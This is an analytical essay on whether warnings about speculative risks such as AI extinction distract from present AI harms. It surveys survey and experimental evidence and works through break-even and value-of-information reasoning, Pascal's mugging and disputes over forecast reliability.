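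Warnings about technology are less frequent than tornado warnings, come from many different people and can take decades to prove right or wrong, so the tornado figures don't apply to them directly. The swine flu programme is the nearest equivalent. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes an "enduring public backlash against flu vaccination", and American officials were still reassuring people about the events of 1976 when another swine flu virus spread around the world in 2009. But the 1976 vaccine had injured people. Much of the later distrust was of the vaccine, and someone who refused an injection in 2009 may have fully believed the warning about the virus.

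## Does attention to speculative risks take attention from present harms?

A false alarm does damage mostly through what people do about it. According to the distraction hypothesis, a warning about a speculative risk does damage even if nobody acts on it, because it takes time and worry away from harms already under way. Nordmann made this complaint about nanotechnology ethicists, and other writers have since made it about the public, governments and research funders.

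### Two versions of the complaint

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". He accepts that climate change and nuclear war are real threats that will take immense effort to reduce. But he objects to listing them with runaway nanobots and murderous AI, because he thinks this makes the real threats seem less urgent.

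Pinker's explanation is that people are bad at judging small probabilities and tend to go by how easily they can picture an event, so someone who can picture a robot uprising as vividly as a nuclear war may worry about both equally. He also fears that a long list of catastrophes will make people give up. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of the people who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. This is only a correlation, and people who already put themselves first may also be gloomier about the future.

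The journal *Nature* made a more political version of the complaint in a 2023 editorial, soon after many prominent AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes the editorial's title, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly reply that people can worry about two things at once. According to the summary in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race each other, brings technology companies investment, weakens calls to regulate them, and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

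Pinker describes a distraction in people's minds, while *Nature* describes one in politics. The second can happen without the first, since a government might neglect biased algorithms even though voters worry about them as much as ever. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) also makes the political argument, that fear of superhuman AI diverts policy attention and funding from observable harms such as job losses and bias.

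### What the argument has to assume

Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument formally. Its first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps AI companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today.

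Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction increased investment in AI. The claim sounds plausible because such talk implies that AI is very powerful, and investors like powerful technology. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think it more likely that ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, prompted both the investment and the worry about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did bring in money, the extra investment might increase present harms without making anyone pay less attention to them. In that case, hype would be an objection to talk of extinction separate from the one about attention.

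They also doubt that executives owe their influence to the subject. Academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement too, and executives in the tobacco and energy industries dominated policy debates by playing risks down. To counter the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future, they cite a complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to use future dangers as a distraction would have had little reason to do this.

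Their main legislative example is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The example is now dated. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites measures that California and New York adopted in 2025 as evidence that political objectives have moved towards catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but allow that there may be some trade-offs. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Their examples show that politicians and companies kept dealing with present harms, but not that these harms received as much attention as they would have without the talk of extinction. Their critics have a similar difficulty, because they would need to show that present harms received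 less attention than they otherwise would have.

The fact that attention is finite does not prove that speculative risks take attention from present harms. Suppose a newspaper runs six articles a month on present harms from AI, then adds four on extinction. It has to make room for them, but it could do so by cutting articles on other subjects.

| What the newspaper does | Articles on present harms | Share of its AI risk coverage |
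|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 6 | 100% |
| Drops four phone reviews | 6 | 60% |
| Drops two phone reviews and two articles on present harms | 4 | 50% |
| Drops six phone reviews, because readers now want more about AI of every kind | 8 | 67% |

Only the third row shows distraction. In the second row, the new attention to speculative risks comes from an unrelated subject, and in the last row, worrying about one kind of risk makes people worry more about the other. The share of coverage that goes to present harms falls in all three rows, so a falling share is evidence of distraction only if the amount of coverage falls too.

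Some people who warn about extinction rank present harms lower. Silva quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that he considered the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. This was Hinton's own ranking, and experiments and surveys are needed to tell whether hearing it made anyone worry less about bias.

### The finite pool of worry

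Pinker's "finite budget" resembles an older idea in psychology, the finite pool of worry, which Elke Weber developed in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. According to this hypothesis, people can only worry so much, so when one threat becomes more prominent, they worry less about others.

Early evidence was fairly favourable to the idea that worry about one risk reduces worry about others. Argentine farmers who became more concerned about the climate became less concerned about politics, and researchers in Britain and the United States found that concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008. The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much harder test, because few events have given so many people a new worry.

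Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 2,777 British residents in April 2019 and questioned 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. People thought climate change was as serious as before on three of four measures. The fourth measure, the average rating of its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. People had also become slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. In June 2020, 55 per cent chose climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

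One of the researchers, Lorraine Whitmarsh, had earlier found that the recession displaced concern about the climate. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may since have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. They also consider whether the school climate strikes and Australian wildfires between the two surveys offset the pandemic's effect. But they think the pandemic should have outweighed these events because it was so much closer to people's lives.

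Ukrainians most affected by the war with Russia were more worried about bad weather linked to climate change than those least affected, although war might be expected to crowd out other worries. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed telephone interviews conducted with 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023, about 19 months after Russia's full-scale invasion. Just over half said the war had changed their life completely. Of these, 56 per cent were highly concerned about suffering such weather within three years, compared with 44 per cent of those least affected. After adjusting for age, sex and region, the researchers estimated that the odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times as great in the worst-affected group.

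The interviews took place at one point in time, so they don't prove that the war increased concern. Anxious people might rate both the war's effect on them and the danger from the weather more highly. Some may also have been thinking about environmental damage from the war. But the people hit hardest by the war worried more about the weather, and one would expect them to worry less if people had only a small, fixed capacity for worry.

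A smaller peacetime study of young British adults, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (Ogunbode, Player and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. People who were more distressed about the climate also worried more often about the economy, politics and their relationships. Differences in temperament could explain this too, since some people worry more in general.

### Evidence that attention does shift

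The amount people talk about a subject seems to be more limited than the amount they worry about it. Evensen and colleagues also examined nearly 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite another study in which people discussed climate change less on social media as COVID-19 cases increased. They also summarise work by researchers who found that in several countries, as in Britain, attention to the climate fell but worry did not necessarily fall with it. Those researchers proposed a "finite pool of attention" as distinct from a finite pool of worry.

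Surveys of how worried people are could miss a real distraction, because journalists and politicians respond partly to what people are talking about. If nobody mentions a harm for six months, it may drop off the agenda even if people would still call it serious when asked.

Some studies have found that worry or political support also fell. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also describe a large survey experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with a message about the climate alone. An experiment in Germany found no such effect from the war in Ukraine.

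A Chinese study of air pollution provides the most relevant contrary result, because it concerns a present harm that people can see and breathe. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, compared surveys of Nanjing residents from 2018–2019 and 2022. In the later survey, people saw air pollution as less of a risk and were more willing to accept any given concentration of fine particles.

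By then the air was cleaner and people had more trust in the government's ability to control pollution, and either change could have given them good reason to worry less. But Liu and colleagues found that neither statistically explained the fall in perceived risk, and they conclude that the pandemic probably reduced it directly. They had only two surveys, about three years apart, so other changes in the city could also have been responsible.

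None of these studies tests the distraction hypothesis, because COVID-19 and the war were emergencies, not speculative risks. They suggest that a speculative risk would have a weaker effect, since it is unlikely to displace worries that persisted through a lockdown. Still, deepfakes and rogue AI might compete for attention more directly than a virus and the climate do, because both concern the same technology and someone worried about AI might focus on only one of them.

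### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

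In each experiment, the researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI, covering either its threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated various outcomes. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. The researchers realised that these ratings might conflate how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment participants separately rated its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

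The table gives the average difference between people who read the existential headlines and people who read nothing. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 69 hypotheses.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
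| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, although the effect was weaker in the June experiment, which used a ten-point scale for the same question. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In February, they made people think AI was more capable of causing those harms, as one would expect if worrying about one risk makes people worry more about others.

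The −0.42 difference in the May experiment gives some reason to doubt the article's title. People who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The result was clearly significant before the adjustment. After it, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05, but that is not proof of no effect.

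A better reason to doubt the result is that the June experiment did not replicate it. That experiment was larger, and each participant rated every statement about immediate harms instead of one chosen at random, which should have made the averages more reliable. Its published figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely, but a small one is possible. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The June experiment included no Britons, who made up half of May's sample, so it can't rule out a larger effect in Britain.

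In June, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact. Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about bias, misinformation or job losses.

The researchers showed people headlines about extinction without taking any other news away. On a real front page, a story about extinction may displace one about a biased hiring program, and readers then never learn about the program. The experiments also measured opinions within minutes of a single exposure, whereas critics worry about years of coverage.

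### Why surveys can't settle what institutions do

A survey respondent can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a committee has to divide a limited agenda or budget. Speculative risks could therefore take much of the attention and money available for present harms without any sign of distraction in public opinion. A handful of officials and donors make these choices, and their priorities may have little to do with the average survey answer. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly read the Hoes and Gilardi experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, which leaves open whether speculative risks divert agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

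The best-known complaint about policy agendas concerns the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) argues that the summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI prioritized speculative catastrophes. It reviews 167 publications on the harms and risks of large AI models and sorts its findings into 14 categories, including discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. It describes a "visibility gap" between this research and what governments discussed.

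The summit's programme partly supports critics who say that speculative risks take attention from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction or catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by comparing it with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming although air pollution and habitat loss also matter.

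But a gap between research and the summit's agenda does not establish that one subject displaced the other. The British government called the summit largely because it was concerned about the most advanced models. Without that concern there might have been no summit, and so no session on fairness. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues have a stronger case if ministers came away believing they had dealt with AI and could turn to something else, but we can't learn whether they did from a literature review.

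Silva notes that AI developers' published safety frameworks also mostly concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They specify what the company must do if a model becomes too capable in one of these areas, but most, except NVIDIA's and Cohere's, have no equivalent for a model that treats Black users worse. This omission matters if the frameworks are the main check on a model before its release, but less so if the company tests for discrimination under another policy.

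News outlets still seem to cover present harms, although Domínguez Hernández and colleagues say that much English-language coverage in 2023 amplified catastrophic risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that reporting on AI stresses tangible effects on society more than academic research does. In its sample of news articles, misuse by malicious people was the second most common category of risk, and misinformation was more prominent than in academic papers.

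### Laws, searches and grants in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on evidence that Grunewald, who works on AI governance, gathered in late 2023, about six months after concern about extinction became prominent. Grunewald sympathized more with the people worried about extinction, but looked for signs that they had drawn attention away from present harms.

The main new American policy was President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers. Some prominent campaigners against present harms welcomed it. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it is evidence only about priorities in 2023.

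Grunewald then used Google search data to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in other subjects. For most of them, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by 0.3.

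These estimates are weak evidence because the model behind them assumes that searches for extinction and for bias have no common cause except general interest in AI, which it controls for. This assumption is unlikely to hold. If a senator held a hearing about both subjects, searches for both would rise on the same day, and the model would wrongly treat interest in extinction as the cause of interest in bias. Grunewald acknowledged that such causes probably existed.

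Some funders were still interested in AI's present harms in late 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so many of the 2023 decisions may have been under way before extinction from AI became a prominent subject. We can't tell from these figures whether donors changed their priorities later.

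Grunewald was only partly right to conclude that the argument about distraction was itself a distraction. Grunewald reasoned that people who agreed about the size of each risk would have little left to dispute. But two people might agree that both extinction and bias deserve work and still need to know whether a campaign about one would take money from the other.

### Who does the research

More recent figures on research appear to support the critics. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on AI and its ethics. Research on AI safety, defined as work on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk, grew from 0.5 per cent of papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4 per cent in 2025 (about 1,290), overtaking research on AI ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers.

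As with the newspaper, a subject's share can fall even if the number of papers on it does not. The number of papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69 over the same period. The conferences almost tripled in size, so these papers' share of the total rose only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.34 per cent. They remained between 5 and 7 per cent of ethics research, which implies that ethics research as a whole also grew severalfold.

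Silva's paper counts are therefore strong evidence that safety research overtook ethics research, but they can't establish whether it displaced ethics research. Most of the new safety researchers might otherwise have worked on making AI more capable, the subject of most papers at these conferences. Or ethics research might have grown even faster if safety had not attracted students and money.

Co-authorship patterns offer a little evidence. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found nearly equal numbers on safety and on ethics. More than 80 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. If the two fields draw on separate groups, safety research is less likely to have grown by recruiting established ethicists. But by Roytburg and Miller's classification, 51 per cent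 of authors with at least two papers had done some work that used terms from both fields. Even groups that rarely write together can also compete for the same grants, jobs and students.

Whether speculative risks take attention from present harms may depend on how people define "AI safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if people define it as the prevention of catastrophes from future systems, they will automatically give lower priority to research on present harms and leave the people who know most about those harms out of political discussions. If a government adopted this definition for an AI safety fund, a researcher who studies biased medical software could apply only by arguing that the work would also help prevent a catastrophe. Research on present harms would then lose funding even if officials and the public were as worried about those harms as before.

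## When does the cost of neglect exceed the cost of attention?

If a fund for preventing AI catastrophes takes money from research on biased medical software, the patients whom that research would have helped are worse off. The fund may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how large it would be, and how much of the danger the fund could remove.

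### The break-even probability

Suppose a harm has a probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, so that the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Attention to the risk costs *c* and removes a share *e* of the expected loss, either by making the harm less likely or by limiting the damage. It is worth its cost if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*

The break-even probability, *p*\*, is the value of *p* that makes the two sides equal:

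*p*\* = *c* / (*e* × *L*)

For example, a $100 million research programme might remove 1 per cent of the expected loss from a possible $1 trillion disaster. If the disaster were certain, the programme would save an expected $10 billion. The programme costs 1 per cent of that, so the break-even probability, *p*\*, is 1 per cent. If the disaster is more likely than this, neglecting it costs more than attending to it.

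The share of the expected loss that the programme would remove, *e*, matters just as much as the probability of the disaster, *p*, though people mostly argue about *p* when they discuss speculative risks. If the programme would remove only 0.1 per cent of the expected loss, the disaster would have to be 10 per cent likely to justify it. A fairly probable harm can still be a poor subject for research if nobody has any idea what to do about it.

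The cost *c* may also be larger than the programme's budget. If the same $100 million would have prevented $300 million of present harm, then *c* is $300 million and *p*\* rises to 3 per cent. If the money comes from a donor who would not have given it to any other cause, *c* stays near $100 million. The distraction hypothesis therefore affects the break-even point, but the speculative risk may be worth the attention even if the hypothesis is true.

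### Why a study can pay when a restriction does not

Suppose a new technology has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $200 billion loss. A government could prevent the loss by restricting the technology, but society would give up $20 billion in benefits. Restricting it at once would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion at a cost of $20 billion, leaving society $10 billion worse off on average than if the government ignored the risk. The restriction would break even if the chance of the loss were 10 per cent.

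The government could also pay $0.1 billion for a study and restrict the technology only if the study finds a danger. Suppose the study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real danger and a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm when there is none.

| What happens | Probability | Value compared with ignoring the risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is real and the study detects it | 4% | +$180 billion | +$7.2 billion |
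| The risk is real and the study misses it | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| There is no risk and the study raises a false alarm | 9.5% | −$20 billion | −$1.9 billion |
| There is no risk and the study finds none | 85.5% | 0 | 0 |

The total is $5.3 billion, or about $5.2 billion after paying for the study. The study is easily worth its cost even though about 70 per cent of alarms would be false. An alarm raises the estimated probability of harm from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent, well above the 10 per cent needed to justify a restriction.

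Economists call the expected gain from learning something before deciding the value of information. It is zero if no possible finding would change the decision. If the harm in this example had an initial probability of only 0.5 per cent, an alarm would raise it to about 4 per cent. The government still shouldn't restrict the technology, so it would have wasted the $0.1 billion it spent on the study. With these figures, the study is worth its cost only if the initial probability is between about 1.4 and 33 per cent. Above that range, the government should restrict the technology even if the study finds nothing.

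A more accurate study would be useful at lower probabilities of harm. If it gave false alarms only 1 per cent of the time, an alarm would raise the probability of harm from 0.5 per cent to about 29 per cent, and the study would be worth about $0.4 billion. The value of studying an unlikely harm therefore depends heavily on how well researchers can tell a real danger from an imaginary one.

In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the asteroid to illustrate a narrower definition of "speculative risk": a risk that may in fact be zero, where research could find out whether it is. They contrast the asteroid with nuclear war, because more observations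 are unlikely to reveal whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade.

The example also assumes that the government can safely wait. If the technology spreads while scientists work, a restriction may come too late, as Collingridge warned. A short delay, such as Anthropic's postponement of a training run in 2026, can allow time for a study while sacrificing much less than a permanent ban would.

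The value of a study also depends on whether the government responds sensibly to the result. Suppose the initial probability is 0.5 per cent, but politicians would restrict the technology after any alarm. The original study would then be worth about −$1.4 billion, because most alarms would be false and each false alarm would lead to a $20 billion mistake. People who oppose a study because they fear it will lead to a ban can therefore be right, but only if they have reason to expect an overreaction.

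### Big bang, low bar

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price wants a slogan for this principle that scientists and journalists will remember as easily as "correlation is not causation". The break-even formula supports the principle, because if *L* is ten times larger and nothing else changes, *p*\* is ten times smaller.

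Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that people should consider the consequences of error when they decide how much evidence to demand. Emergency departments admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Douglas concludes that scientists, like everyone else, should consider the consequences of their mistakes.

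The probability that justifies acting can be very low or very high, depending on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as admitting a healthy person, a doctor should admit anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of having one. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when it is at least 91 per cent sure of guilt.

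Price applies this reasoning to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. He argues that *Nature* could not have had enough expertise to dismiss the concerns of leading researchers such as Stuart Russell, especially with the certainty that such high stakes require. He doesn't try to prove that AI will cause a catastrophe. He also criticises the editorial for questioning the motives of the scientists involved. Because wrongly ignoring an extinction risk would be so harmful, he thinks people need a much stronger case for setting it aside than for considering it.

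This is a good argument against dismissal, but it doesn't show how much attention a risk deserves. Price's phrase "taking a risk seriously" could mean funding a study or stopping a technology, which have very different break-even points. In the earlier example, the study was worthwhile above 1.4 per cent and an immediate restriction only above 10 per cent.

He also suggests commercial aviation as a standard of safety, with about one serious accident in every 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. But a limit on acceptable risk is not a threshold for funding research, because a particular study of a risk far above the limit might still be a waste if it could not reduce the danger.

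### Pascal's mugging

If the bar for attention falls as the possible loss grows, someone could demand almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", a name the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. It contains 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal.

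The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal in extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is only a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep such a promise, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days, and the wallet is worth only one day to him. He hands it over because he always maximises expected value.

Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry about his principle. He replies that in practice people must rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply distinguishes AI from the mugger if the claimed probabilities deserve some trust, but it doesn't help with a risk whose probability really is tiny.

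Pascal could instead argue that bigger promises are less believable. Earlier in the dialogue, he thinks the mugger much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the story, and Pascal proposes that the probability falls as fast as the reward grows, so that no single promise is worth the wallet. The mugger then introduces a crowd of associates who are silently making the same promise, and the expected value becomes unlimited again. Pascal can revise his probabilities again, but his only reason to do so is to keep his wallet.

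Hiller and Hasan's own solution is that there could be many muggers. A different stranger might reward Pascal just as lavishly for refusing, and he has no reason to consider this less likely. The two remote possibilities cancel out, leaving only the certain loss of his wallet if he pays. They don't think people should ignore small probabilities in general. A car journey, for example, has a small chance of making the climate worse and an even smaller chance of making it better, so the two do not cancel.

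This reply works well against warnings with no evidence behind them. The new chemical that King and colleagues imagine might just as easily save all life as destroy it. But chemists had a reason to expect CFCs to harm the ozone layer and no comparable reason to expect them to protect it. A speculative risk therefore deserves attention when some evidence or theory makes harm more likely than an equally large benefit.

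A government can also limit the problem by deciding whose losses to count. Some advocates of preventing extinction include the trillions of people who might live later, which makes *L* almost unlimited. Shulman and Thornley point out that this argument would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation, so democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the loss is huge but finite, so a small enough probability can still fall below the break-even point.

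None of these replies gives a complete theory of tiny probabilities. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must have an unattractive feature. Suppose a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of life. She can swap it for a ticket that offers ten times as many years but is 0.1 per cent less likely to work, and she can repeat the swap as often as she likes. Each swap looks sensible, but after 10,000 of them she has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting any extra life.

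A theory that recommends the whole series is reckless, because following it means giving up a sure benefit for a minute chance of a gigantic one. If the theory instead recommends stopping at some point, it is timid, because following it means turning down an enormous improvement to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

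The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people may set the theory aside when the values are huge. This is reasonable advice about the mugger, who relies on the theory to get the wallet, but it gives no guidance about a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 1,000. People can use probabilities of that size without solving the paradox, as they already do when they buy insurance or design aircraft.

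### Too many risks

Even if every speculative risk were worth some attention on its own, nobody could attend to all of them. If 1,000 scientists each proposed a $100 million programme against a different catastrophe, the total would be $100 billion. The break-even formula can rule out some of the proposals, but it doesn't rank the rest.

A funder can rank programmes against speculative risks by the expected loss each prevents per dollar, *p* × *e* × *L* / *c*, where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *e* is the share of the expected loss that the programme removes, *L* is the loss if the disaster happens, and *c* is the programme's cost. Suppose two disasters would each cost $1 trillion. The first has a 2 per cent probability, and a $100 million programme would remove 1 per cent of the expected loss, saving $2 per dollar. The second has a 0.5 per cent probability, but the same sum would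 remove 10 per cent of the expected loss, saving $5 per dollar. The funder should put the less likely disaster first because the same spending prevents more expected loss.

The funder can also begin with small sums. Initial reviews of all 1,000 risks, at $1 million each, would cost $1 billion and could rule out most of the risks before anyone started a large programme. People will often learn more from the first million dollars spent on an unexamined risk than from the hundredth million spent on a familiar one.

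There are too many rival risks to treat every warning as an emergency, but that is a poor reason to dismiss them all. Price recommends listening to people with relevant expertise, which would shorten the list considerably, though some of the remaining warnings would still be false.

### Probabilities too unreliable to use

Both the formula and the ranking require a probability, and for many speculative risks nobody has a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters can justify a probability only by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, by using a well-tested model, as astronomers do with asteroids, or by relying on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are no similar events and no reliable models for human extinction by AI, which leaves only judgement.

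Estimates of the extinction risk from AI vary widely. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12 per cent, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero.

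We can't use forecasters' track records to decide whom to believe about very rare events, because people who forecast ordinary events well may still judge rare ones badly. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports a figure below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that this person was less accurate than someone who reported every probability correctly.

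Price replies that imprecise and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management. NASA's engineers also had to make their estimates for the space shuttle without large trials. When people cannot avoid a choice, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to use the estimates they have.

The break-even formula gives a more specific answer, and a decision-maker using it needs to know only whether *p* is above or below *p*\*. Suppose 8 billion lives are valued at $1 million each, a tenth of the figure that American agencies use, for a total of $8,000 trillion. A $100 million programme that removed a thousandth of the risk would then break even at a probability of 1 in 80,000. The median superforecaster's estimate is about 300 times higher, so the programme would be worthwhile even if that group had greatly exaggerated the danger.

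A restriction that costs $10 trillion and halves the risk has a break-even probability of 0.25 per cent. The AI experts' median estimate is well above that, the superforecasters' median is only a little above it, and many individual estimates are below it, so the forecasts don't show whether the restriction is worth its cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore succeeds against burdensome restrictions that depend on a particular estimate, but not against cheap research. They direct it mostly at restrictions, arguing that a democratic government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever proposes such a policy must justify the probability behind it. Price puts the burden of proof on people who want to set the risk aside. These positions are compatible, because a government can demand strong evidence both before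 it restricts a technology and before it refuses to study one.

The value of *e* is also uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If so, *e* is negative and the policy would not be justified at any probability. But their claim is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation, so it deserves the same scrutiny as the estimates they reject.

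### The benefits that restraint gives up

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, worries more about people forgetting the benefits of new technology than about bad estimates of its harms. When a regulator delays a good drug, for example, hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting. Thierer favours "permissionless innovation", in which companies can generally introduce new products without approval and governments deal with problems as they arise.

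Thierer's main example from AI is driverless cars. About 40,000 people died on American roads in 2016. He cites a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, in which a 5 per cent regulatory delay leads to 15,500 additional deaths and a 25 per cent delay to 112,400. These figures depend on a forecast that the cars will eventually prevent most fatal crashes, so the benefits were speculative too. But Thierer was right to expect the technology to become safer than human drivers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say that it is now safer and that people still resist it.

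Encryption is another case where restrictions could have blocked large benefits. In the 1990s, the American government limited exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself a way to read private messages. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, recounts that court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these restrictions back. Encryption then became essential to online banking and shopping.

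The cost of a restriction should include the loss of such benefits. At $10 million a life, 15,500 deaths would cost $155 billion, nearly eight times the cost assumed in the earlier example. At that cost, a restriction that prevents a $200 billion loss would break even only if the harm were about 78 per cent likely.

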